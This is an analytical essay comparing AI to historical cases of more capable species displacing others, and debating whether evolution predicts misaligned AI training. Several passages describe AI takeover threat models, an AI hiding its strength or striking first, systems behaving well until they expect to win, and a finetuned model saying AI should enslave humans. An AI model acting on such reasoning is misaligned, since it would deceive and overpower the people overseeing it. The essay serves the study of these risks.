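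Hosts can evolve defenses against parasites over generations. Reed warblers throw out eggs that look wrong, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like the warblers' own. Microbial parasites often keep up because they reproduce much faster than their hosts. People would change more slowly than AI, since developers can release new systems several times within one human generation.

But developers, unlike babies or managers, have direct access to the inside of the more intelligent party. In this respect people are more like the fungus than the ant. LeCun relied on this advantage in his debate with Russell, but people would lose it to a system that trained its own successors.

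## What happens to the less capable when a more capable competitor arrives

If people lost control of machines more capable than themselves, people would be in roughly the position other animals were in when humans arrived. Many large species died out, a few species became far more numerous than their wild ancestors had been, and some have recovered because humans chose to protect them. We can get some idea from this history of what the outcome depends on, but we can't use it to predict what machines would do.

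### Large mammals after humans arrived

Cosmos reports that at least 161 species of large mammal have died out in the past 50,000 years. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) puts the loss at around half of all land mammal species weighing more than 40 kilograms. The biggest animals did worst, with only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eater that weighed a tonne or more surviving to the year 1000.

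The main evidence that humans caused the extinctions of large animals is their timing. According to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a research review, well-dated extinctions in places with no earlier human species always came around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were severe in those places and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived beside evolving humans for a very long time. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared countries worldwide and found that the severity of extinction followed the history of human settlement much more closely than changes in climate.

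Some researchers still think climate mattered a good deal. In South America, the giant ground sloths and their contemporaries disappeared as the last Ice Age ended, and *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* calls the evidence about the cause inconclusive. People may have overhunted the animals, a changing climate may have already put them in decline, or people may have killed off populations that the climate had reduced.

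The dispute is sharpest in Australia. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* analyzed 659 fossil ages and found no link between the extinctions and how dry or variable the climate was. But there is little direct evidence of hunting. Researchers once took a cut on an extinct giant kangaroo's leg bone as a sign of butchery, but *Australia's First Peoples* now concludes that people probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilized. According to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*, a few well-dated fossils could still shift the evidence toward either side.

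Hunting could have wiped out the Australian animals even though they seem to have lasted about 13,500 years after people arrived, because large animals breed slowly. If hunters killed slightly more animals than were born, so that a population of 100,000 shrank by 0.1% a year, it would take about 7,000 years to fall to 100. Over a hunter's 60-year life, numbers would drop by about 6%, which he would probably not notice. The dispute over the cause is hard to settle because a slightly worse climate could produce the same decline.

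The case that humans were a major cause of the extinctions seems to us strong for the world as a whole and weaker for Australia. *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025) questions whether such extinctions would show that people are inevitably destructive, and they need not show that. Hunters who wanted meat could have wiped out a species without meaning to or knowing it. A common explanation for the milder losses in Africa is that humans were still poor hunters when animals there first met them, so the animals had time to become wary. If that is right, people may have a better chance with AI whose abilities grow slowly than with AI that overtakes them in a few years.

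### The mammals that did well

*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and their livestock about 630 million. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, or 3 kilograms for each person alive, and wild marine mammals about 40 million. The estimates for wild mammals are rough, ranging from 13 to 38 million tonnes on land and 20 to 80 million at sea. Critics who extrapolated from local population densities got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) called unreasonably high. Even if wild land mammals did weigh 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would make up less than a tenth of the combined weight of humans, livestock and wild mammals.

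*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals had a total mass of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. The mass of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while the combined mass of humans and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes.

Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains that people cleared land, bred more productive crops and used fossil fuels to make fertiliser, so the Earth now supports a far greater weight of mammals than it did before. Wild mammals declined even though people were producing more food, not only taking over what wild animals used to eat. This is a reason to doubt that growth alone would ensure plenty for everyone, which is what some people expect if AGI makes the world very rich.

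The other mammals that gained from living alongside humans were the ones people had a use for. Dogs alone have a combined weight about equal to that of all wild land mammals. A species can therefore become more numerous because of a more capable one, though its members may not live well, as with cattle.

### Neanderthals and gorillas

Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe. Their brains were at least as large as ours, and they made complex tools, controlled fire and hunted large animals. They are therefore a better test than mammoths of whether a gap in intelligence decides which species survives, though nobody knows how their reasoning compared with that of modern humans, since brain size is a crude guide.

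One explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is that there were too few of them. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of between 50 and 5,000 people, with no modern humans present. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest. When the researchers added the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population and random swings in births and deaths, populations of every size could die out within 10,000 years. This shows that bad luck could have been enough, but it doesn't explain why Neanderthals survived for hundreds of thousands of years and then died out around the time modern humans arrived.

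Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2017 that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being better at anything. Suppose 1,000 newcomers settle among 9,000 residents, and neither group has any advantage. By chance alone, one group's descendants will eventually make up the whole population, and the newcomers have a 10% chance of being that group. If more people keep arriving from Africa and hardly anyone moves the other way, the newcomers will almost certainly take over. Machines could similarly replace people if they kept arriving in large numbers, even if each machine was no more capable than a person.

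Climate probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, since Europe went through several abrupt cold spells around that time, but Neanderthals had survived earlier ones. When Axel Timmermann modelled climate, interbreeding and competition together in 2020, he got a realistic extinction only if modern humans were considerably better at getting food. We can't tell from his model why they were better, and the reason may have been larger social networks or better tools rather than individual intelligence.

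Neanderthals also partly merged with the people who replaced them. Most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so "extinction" is not quite the right word. The merger preserved some Neanderthal genes but, as far as anyone can tell, none of the Neanderthal way of life.

Mountain gorillas have fared better. In the early 1980s about 250 remained in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. By the 2015–16 census there were 604, and the gorillas in Uganda's Bwindi forest brought the total to more than 1,000. In 2011 Martha Robbins and colleagues compared gorilla groups that received only ordinary protection with groups that guards also visited daily and vets treated. The closely guarded groups had grown by about 4% a year over several decades, while the others had shrunk slightly. Over roughly the same period, the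 closely related Grauer's gorilla lost more than half its numbers to war, mining and hunting in eastern Congo.

The two kinds of gorilla presumably don't differ much in intelligence, and neither did the people around them. Mountain gorillas recovered because governments and charities paid for guards, and tourists paid a lot to see the animals. This supports the view that the weaker party's fate depends on the aims of the stronger one. It also shows that the weaker party can be treated well even when not everyone is kind, since many people would still have hunted the gorillas if nobody had stopped them.

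### Competitive exclusion

In ecology, the principle of competitive exclusion describes what happens when neither side protects the other. It states that two species limited by exactly the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested this with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism with no brain. When he grew *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* together in glass tubes on the same bacteria, *P. aurelia* always drove the other out. *P. caudatum* survived beside a third species, *P. bursaria*, because *P. bursaria* fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube.

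The standard mathematics comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. If M is the number of machines and P the number of people, it says that

dM/dt = r × M × (1 − (M + aP) / K₁)

dP/dt = s × P × (1 − (P + bM) / K₂)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change, and r and s are how fast each grows when it has plenty of room. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the number of each that the environment could support without the other. The numbers a and b measure competition, where b is how much of the room for people each machine takes up, and a is how much of the room for machines each person takes up.

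Suppose there is room for 1,000 machines or 100 people, and each machine takes up 0.5 of a human place. A full population of machines would take up 500 human places, but there are only 100, so the human population shrinks to nothing. If each machine instead takes up 0.05 of a human place, and each person takes up 0.5 of a machine place, a full population of machines takes up only 50 of the 100 human places, so people can survive. Setting both rates of change to zero gives M + 0.5P = 1,000 and P + 0.05M = 100, and the populations settle at about 974 machines and 51 people.

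People survive in this model if b × K₁ is less than K₂, which here means each machine must take less than 0.1 of a place from them. The condition doesn't depend on intelligence, so people would survive alongside a brilliant machine that needs nothing they need, but would starve if a stupid one covered the farmland with copies of itself.

Intelligence can still matter indirectly, because it can change the numbers in the equations. Suppose machines found a way to support 3,000 of themselves where there had been room for 1,000. If each still took up 0.05 of a person's place, together they would take up 150 places and people would die out, even though each machine took no more than before. Intelligence could also reduce the overlap between what machines and people use, for example if machines moved their power stations into space. The model doesn't predict which they would do, and a machine with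 no regard for people would have no reason to prefer reducing the overlap.

At first, people and machines would compete for few of the same resources, since machines don't eat food. But machines need electricity, metals, cooling and land, and a solar farm can occupy a field that would have grown food. Unlike *P. caudatum*, people could limit their competitor by law. A law that limited machines to 150 would leave room for 25 people, even if each machine took the place of half a person. The model treats both sides as populations that grow whenever they can, so it applies to people only if they fail to make or enforce such laws.

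### Trade with a more productive partner

Economists have a more hopeful theory based on comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain when each does the work for which it gives up least. In this theory, a less capable party can always offer something worth buying.

Suppose a machine can design ten parts or clean ten rooms in a day, and a person can design one part or clean five rooms. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up designing one part for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only a fifth of a part. If the machine gives her half a part per room, she can clean five rooms and receive 2.5 parts, instead of the one she could have designed. The machine gives up 2.5 parts, instead of the five it could have designed in the half day it would need to clean those rooms. The economist Noah Smith used this kind of reasoning in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in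 the age of AI* (2024). He argued that as long as computing power is scarce, it will make sense to reserve it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people.

This shows that trade would benefit both sides, but not that the person could live on what she earned. The machine could clean a room at a cost of one part, so nobody will pay her more than that, and she can earn at most five parts a day. Suppose machines are cheap to copy, and the land and energy that keep her alive could run another one. That machine would produce ten parts a day, so its owner could pay nearly ten a day to use the land and energy, which she couldn't match with an income of five.

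The usual textbook example compares two countries with fixed populations, so it leaves out the question of whose upkeep is the better use of land, which matters if one party can be copied. Smith recognises this exception and suggests that governments could reserve resources such as energy for people. Ownership would also help. If the person in the cleaning example owned the land, she could rent it out for nearly ten parts a day and live better than she did by cleaning. People's survival would then depend on their keeping their property and on someone enforcing their right to it, which the theory of trade assumes.

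Whether trade is worthwhile also depends on how much time the two sides spend dealing with each other. If explaining the job and checking the work took half a day of the machine's time, it would make five fewer parts itself and gain nothing from hiring her. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that people don't trade with ants because there is no way to explain a task to them or agree on a price. Ants could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes, finding cracks in buildings and driving off other insects. AI systems can already talk to people, so Grace thinks the comparison gives little reason to expect them to refuse to trade.

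She is right that a difference in ability doesn't by itself rule out trade, and that people who cite ants usually overlook the fact that we can't talk to them. But being able to talk is not enough if the other side can take what it wants. If bees learnt to speak, beekeepers would be unlikely to start trading with them for honey unless the bees could also withhold it. Human workers could also be so slow and make so many mistakes that they would be more trouble than they were worth in a workshop where everything else ran at machine speed.

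Working horses are a more worrying case, because people could work with them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Feeding them had taken roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, while tractors ran on fuel that didn't need cropland. The economic historian Gregory Clark remarked that British horses could always have found work at some wage, but that the wage no longer covered their feed. People replaced horses without any hostility toward them, and many farmers were fond of theirs.

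Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and learn new trades. Earlier machines also raised wages over the long run, mainly because people moved to work the machines couldn't do. AGI could, by definition, do most intellectual work, and with capable robots there might not be much work left to move to. People would then differ from horses in their property and political rights, so how they fared would depend heavily on whether they kept those rights.

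### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures might stop serving people even if no AI system ever tries to take power. They serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If machines could do all of this, the institutions would carry on without having to keep people satisfied.

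Each step could be reasonable for whoever took it. A company replaces its accountants because its rival has done so. A ministry lets software assess benefit claims because the software is faster and makes fewer errors. After enough of these decisions, people may have no jobs to strike from and little tax to withhold. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of which are paid out of wages. A government that got the same money from a few companies running machines would have more reason to listen to those companies.

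Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add that losses in one area would make it harder to recover in another. Normally, voters can restrain companies, and consumers and workers can put pressure on governments. If companies dominated politics while machines wrote most of what people read, neither check would work well.

States that live on oil offer some evidence. Political scientists have found that governments with large oil revenues tend to be less accountable, probably because they don't need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway is a clear exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the money into a fund for its citizens. So the need for people's labour is one of several supports for their rights, and strong institutions may survive without it. However, Norway still needs people to staff its offices and army, and a state run entirely by machines would not.

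One objection to this argument is that people with obedient AI systems could tell them to defend human interests. A voter could ask her assistant to read every bill and warn her when one weakened her rights. This would help if ordinary people's assistants were about as good as those of companies and governments, and if the warnings led to action. But people often know that a competitive race is bad for them and can't stop it by themselves. For example, every shop on a street might prefer to close on Sundays, but stay open because a shop that closed alone would lose customers. The argument establishes that alignment with individual users may not be enough, but it is less convincing about how likely the worst result is, because governments have sometimes stopped such races, for example by limiting working hours.

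### What a conflict would cost

Optimists argue that machines would avoid open conflict even if their aims differed from ours, because fighting uses up resources and there are usually better options. Many animals leave each other alone even though they could do harm. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk through herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, and the monkeys tolerate them. The wolves catch rodents in about two-thirds of their attempts among the monkeys but only about a quarter elsewhere, so they would lose a good hunting ground if they ate a baby monkey. People and jellyfish mostly keep out of each other's way, and people ignore most plankton.

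Counting such peaceful pairs is misleading, though. Plankton are safe from deliberate harm mainly because they have nothing people want. Large land mammals were good to eat and lived where people wanted to live, and about half of those species are gone. An AGI would have reasons not to ignore humans, since they occupy the best land, control the electricity and might build a rival machine.

The more serious form of the argument comes from bargaining theory. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, because war destroys something, there is normally a peaceful settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose people and a group of AI systems disagree over resources worth 100. The AI side would have a 70% chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. The AI side can then expect 70 minus 10,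 or 60, from a fight, and people can expect 30 minus 10, or 20. Any agreement that gives the AI side between 60 and 80 is better for both.

The example also shows how little this might protect people. If the AI side had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1 in a war, it could expect 98 out of 100 from fighting, so it would never need to offer people more than 2. Large losses from conflict give the stronger side a reason to keep the peace, but the weaker side's share still depends on how well it could do in a war.

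Fearon also explained why rational parties sometimes fight anyway, and one of his reasons fits AI rather well. Suppose people expect the AI side's chance of winning to rise from 70% to 95% within a year. After that, it could expect 85 from a fight, so it would leave people at most 15. If that share would be permanent, people would do better to fight now and expect 20. The AI side could promise not to demand more later, but people could not enforce the promise. If the AI side foresaw an attack, it would have a reason to hide its strength or strike first.

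Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and AI systems with different aims would by default be in a trap where each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue when someone breaks them. Regular trade would give both sides something to lose. This might well reduce the danger of a sudden attack while machines still need human factories and power stations. But it would also let machines accumulate wealth, which is one way people could gradually lose influence. And machines that could run the factories themselves would have less to lose from ending the trade.

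### Merging into one evolving unit

People and machines might also stop being separate competitors. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that the two could merge into a single unit on which natural selection acts. The cells of all animals and plants descend from a similar merger, in which one microbe came to live inside another and the two came to reproduce as one.

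Partnerships between humans and AI can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, just as individuals can. Rainey points out that this wouldn't require putting AI into human genes. A law could require every child to receive a device loaded with what the parents' AI had learnt from them. Families would then pass on both their genes and their AI, and the combinations that left the most children would spread.

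He supports this with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two types of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. They put mixtures of both into 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance, used each to start two new ones and threw away the rest. The green type grew faster and took over every well when they chose the survivors at random, but when they chose by balance, both types were still there after 35 rounds. So outsiders can make selection work on a partnership even when the partners have no tendency to stay together.

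Those 35 rounds took ten weeks. Thirty-five human generations, at 27 years each, would take over 900 years, while companies replace their AI systems every few months. For natural selection to act on families, they would also have to own AI systems that differed from one another and stayed in the family, whereas today millions of people use the same few models. For both reasons, natural selection on families seems unlikely to have much effect before other changes overtake it.

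*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a faster route. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and hire people to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and competition would favour the kinds of company that spread most reliably. Rainey expects such companies to choose and keep workers based on how well they comply with the AI's routines. This process needs no change in human genes and could go through many generations in a decade.

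A partnership with AI would not guarantee people an equal say. In the ancient partnership between microbes, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which holds nearly all the cell's genes. The other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and have lost most of their own genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, and that having created AI would not protect them. Mitochondria have lasted well over a billion years in that role, so a merger of this kind could greatly improve humanity's chances of survival while leaving people with no control over their future.

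## Whether the evolution of human aims predicts what AI training produces

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people want as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, status and company, and they use contraception to have sex without having children. Hardly any man donates sperm as often as clinics will let him, although it would be an easy way to have dozens of children. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI system to be helpful could similarly produce a system with other aims. The argument compares evolution with the training of a single system, so it doesn't require AI systems to compete or reproduce.

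### From ice cream to AI

Our ancestors survived better if they liked sugar, salt and fat. Their descendants invented ice cream, and later sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Overcoming Bias, 2025), lists the liking for both among the book's examples of wants that would have been very hard to predict, along with peacocks' liking for giant colourful tails. Soares adds Oreos and fast food on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He says that enjoying tasty food once led people to eat healthily, but new technology turned a small difference between what was tasty and what was healthy into a big one.

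In AI training, gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights to improve its score, corresponds to natural selection. The score corresponds to the number of descendants, the weights to genes, and the powers a system gains after training to modern technology. Suppose developers reward an assistant whenever users say they are satisfied. During training, it can satisfy them only by helping. If it could later choose its users or write their replies, it could achieve the aim it had learnt without helping anyone.

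Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences would be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned" with ours. Inspecting the system beforehand might not help predict them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, nobody can predict a person's behaviour from her DNA, and engineers know even less about how an AI's weights relate to its behaviour.

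The human case shows that strong selection for one result can produce a creature that wants something else, but not how often this happens or how bad the result is. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that humans are a great success by the measure of natural selection, since intelligence greatly increased their numbers. There are more than 8 billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees. Contraception could still reverse this growth. It takes about 2.1 children per woman to replace the parents, so if women everywhere had 1.4, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the one before. After ten generations there would be about 140 million people, still hundreds of times the number of chimpanzees.

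People also still want most of what selection favoured, including children. Many couples go through years of fertility treatment to have a child. Birth control is thousands of years old, so modern technology did not suddenly separate sex from reproduction. A sceptic could say that human aims have stayed fairly close to what selection rewarded, even in cities very different from the places where our ancestors evolved.

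Whether "fairly close" would be good enough for AI depends on which differences matter. Yudkowsky says that an alien who studied human evolution would have expected people's favourite food to be something like bear fat with honey and salt. When someone made this dish in 2025, it was surprisingly good. So the alien would have been right that people like sweet, salty, fatty food, and wrong only about the recipe. But sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness almost perfectly while being useless as food. An AI that valued something close to human happiness might likewise preserve the part its training measured but leave out what makes happiness worth having.

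The title of Hanson's review suggests another difficulty. If knowing a mind's origins tells us so little about what it will want in new conditions, we can't predict what our descendants will want either, and few people think that is a reason not to have children. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that our descendants will at least inherit human brains.

### What evolution shaped

Quintin Pope criticized the comparison two years before the book came out, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that evolution shaped people's aims only indirectly, through genes that build a brain that can learn and circuits that make some experiences rewarding. The brain then acquires particular wants over a lifetime, and they disappear when the person dies. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits of information, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections.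 That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, far too few for genes to specify everything a person will care about. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not desire it.

Gradient descent directly changes the weights, which store whatever aims an AI system has learnt. Pope therefore rejects the idea that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then released them into the modern world. A prehistoric child and a modern child are separate learners with different experiences. The modern child wants ice cream because she has eaten it and found it rewarding, so her case is weak evidence about whether one learner's aims will change when its training ends.

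The two sides match the parts of evolution to different parts of AI development:

| In human evolution | Yudkowsky and Soares's match | Pope's match |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' choice of network designs and training methods |
| Genes | Weights | Training code and the rule for giving rewards |
| Learning during one life | What the system works out while in use | Gradient descent |
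| A person's wants | The system's aims while in use | Aims stored in the weights |
| The move to modern life | Release, with new powers | A new training run on different data |

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* makes a mathematical case that gradient descent corresponds to evolution. Under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. If taller plants leave more seeds, for example, average height rises in proportion to how steeply the number of seeds rises with height. Gradient descent makes the same kind of change but calculates it directly instead of waiting for generations of plants to live and die. Buckman compares learning within a lifetime to what a language model learns from examples in its prompt.

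This shows that both processes increase a score in a similar way. It doesn't establish whether an AI system's aims are already in its weights when training ends or form later, while it works. Pope's comparison better fits a chatbot that answers a question and forgets it, while Yudkowsky and Soares's would better fit an agent that works for months, learns from what happens, and develops new goals.

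Pope thinks the closest human parallel to training is learning within one lifetime, because reward and experience then act directly on the network that produces behaviour. Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, develop this point in their 2025 reply to the book. They say that someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably think so too.

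The example supports their argument less than it seems to. Medieval Europeans were taught that usury was a sin, but the Medici bank still earned interest by disguising loans as exchanges of foreign currency. Some of its bankers may have sincerely believed the teaching. Their upbringing predicted what they would say about lending better than it predicted what they would do when they could profit from it.

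### Culture and sudden leaps

Pope's essay is mainly about the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields and the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. People who expect this often cite humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft with almost no genetic change. Like Henrich, Pope attributes the human leap to culture. A brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learnt reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

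He says that to repeat this, developers would have to build a learner inside the AI whose goals did not refer to human values, give it billions of times more computing than the training process around it, and let it run without supervision. He compares doing so to using landmines as hubcaps. Developers can instead watch what a system is learning and correct it as they go.

Critics replied that understanding one event in human history well doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every question about AI. Culture also can't explain the human leap without brains that can absorb it. Pope grants that AI might still advance very fast by doing AI research or gathering its own data, but he expects developers to be able to run experiments along the way. His arithmetic removes one reason to expect a sudden leap but doesn't show how much time people would have.

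In late 2024, companies began selling models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which has led some readers to ask whether his conditions are being met. These models can think a great deal between changes to their weights. But they begin each problem with concepts learnt from human text, including concepts of what people value, whereas a baby has to learn nearly everything from scratch. Developers can also reward or penalise particular steps in the reasoning, while natural selection could not act on an animal's thoughts. Developers would lose that advantage if models came to reason in a form that people couldn't read.

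### Whether the differences make kindness less likely

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but in an online supplement to their book, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the differences make AIs less likely to be kind. In their view, our ancestors had to seem trustworthy long before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. The genome could not hold complete instructions for when to lie, so the simplest way for genes to make people seem like good friends was to make them actually be good friends.

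Gradient descent has far more room to store what it learns than evolution has in the genome. Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 1,000 times the genome's 750 megabytes. Such a model could store separate patterns for a huge number of conversations and sound like a friend in all of them without being one. It can likewise learn what drunk people say without getting drunk. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one person.

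This is a plausible account of why friendship evolved, but it weakens the argument from contraception. If a small genome explains why selection produced real friends, it also helps explain why selection did not produce people who want descendants above all. The extra room in a network could hold a pretence of kindness, but it could also hold the aim the developers intended, which a genome could not. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that evolution would almost certainly give different results if it started again from jellyfish. If so, we can learn from human history that a mismatch between training and aims is possible, but not how likely it is.

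They also argue that engineers can correct an AI only while it is too weak to resist them, and that the alignment must still hold once it is strong enough to defeat them. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through this range slowly enough for people to notice problems and fix them. The book's supplement compares this to raising dragons, which will roast their keepers once grown, however slowly they grow. Slow progress does help people fix faults that appear while systems are still weak, but it helps much less with a system that behaves well until it expects to win.

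### A coin at the end of the level

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison with evolution, the optimistic speaker objects that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they train for. That is usually true, but Lauro Langosco and colleagues found an exception in a 2022 video game experiment. They trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still jumped over monsters and gaps skilfully, but it had learnt to go right instead of to get the coin.

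This is better evidence for the book's conclusion than contraception is, because it involves gradient descent and a single learner. It also supports Pope's view that developers can correct such mistakes, since the failure became much rarer when the coin was elsewhere in even a few per cent of the training levels. But the researchers knew which two aims their training had failed to distinguish. Developers who had not thought of the difference between pleasing users and helping them would not know which cases to add.

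### Bringing up an AI

If AI training is more like lifetime learning than evolution, perhaps developers should learn from parents. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests looking at the parents, grandparents and teachers who raise children. Most children come to care about some of the people around them without anyone writing down a definition of human welfare.

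But upbringing relies a good deal on what children are born with. *Why can't we just make a "child AI" and raise it?* compares teaching an AI human values to teaching a cat English, which no amount of effort will achieve. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife, Luella, tried something similar when they began raising a baby chimpanzee called Gua alongside their son, Donald. Gua learnt to use a spoon and obey simple requests, but never to speak. Donald began to imitate her food calls, and the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

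A language model learns to talk without a human brain, so the cat is a bad comparison for language, but caring may be different. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues compared identical and fraternal seven-year-old twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and other children to genes. They found no clear effect of the twins' shared home. In a 2016 study of adopted children, Luke Hyde and colleagues found that antisocial behaviour in birth mothers predicted callousness in toddlers they had not raised, but the link was weaker when adoptive mothers gave more praise and encouragement. Upbringing can apparently help a child who starts at a disadvantage. We can't learn from either study what it would do for a learner with no inherited social instincts.

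Developers have some advantages over parents. Parents can't rewire a child who enjoys hurting her brother, whereas developers choose what an AI is rewarded for. Developers can also provide far more examples. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at least 100,000 times as much. An AI with so many examples might learn from text what a child needs instincts to learn, or it might only become very good at predicting how caring people talk.

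Training an AI to do one narrow thing can also change its behaviour elsewhere in ways that upbringing doesn't. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with hidden security holes. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. An apprentice programmer who learnt to leave security holes would be unlikely to draw that conclusion. The effect disappeared when the request in each example explained that the insecure code was for a security class. So the model seems to have learnt something about what sort of character it was, and what it learnt from the same code depended on the reason given for writing it.

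### Bounded alignment

In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai models AGI on animals and humans and concludes that nobody will ever align an AGI completely. We don't expect perfect behaviour from children or dogs, however well we train them. He proposes aiming for behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible.

Minai thinks usefulness and safety conflict. To be safe, an agent must be obedient, honest and predictable, but to be useful it must also act without constant guidance, set its own smaller goals, invent solutions and keep learning. He argues that even a robot waiter would need all these abilities, and that they would let it deceive and disobey. As it kept learning, it could also lose any good habits it had when it left the factory.

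Part of this conclusion comes from his definition of a generally intelligent agent as one that exploits its environment "on its own behalf". He also gives such agents a built-in drive for self-preservation, which leads to other drives, such as seeking dominance. If AGI means a system with interests of its own, it will be hard to make it serve only ours. But an AI system might do most intellectual work without such drives, and his argument would then apply to it only in part. The conflict between flexibility and predictability would remain, because nobody can check in advance how an agent will act in every situation its makers failed to foresee.

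The standard he proposes may also be too low for a powerful system. If a widely used AI takes a billion actions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it still takes 100,000 unacceptable actions a day. We tolerate occasional bad behaviour from people and dogs because one person or dog can usually do only limited damage.

Minai's advice about training doesn't depend on his definition. Developers now usually train a model on large amounts of text and teach it good conduct afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values from the start, in stages that match what the system can do, as people do with children. Some evidence supports starting early. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues trained small language models with feedback from the beginning, which produced much less offensive text than models that got the feedback only at the end. In January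 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported that adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's early training cut its rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after later training but did not disappear. Neither study taught values in stages, so the most distinctive part of Minai's proposal remains untested.

### An experiment to separate the comparisons

AI training would resemble evolution if developers set only a final score, the system had no concept of what they really wanted, and it formed its aims during long periods without correction. It would resemble a child's upbringing if the system understood what people wanted before the rewards began and got feedback on its reasons across many kinds of situation. Current training combines the two, because models learn human concepts from text and then often get rewards only for finishing a task.

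Researchers could test how much each feature matters by training 400 small models to advise simulated customers. In training, customers would always approve of the advice that was good for them. Only half the models would first learn from text what is good for customers. Within each half, 100 models would get feedback on every step of their reasoning, and 100 would get only a final score for approval. The researchers would then add customers who like bad advice and see whether each model tried to please them or help them.

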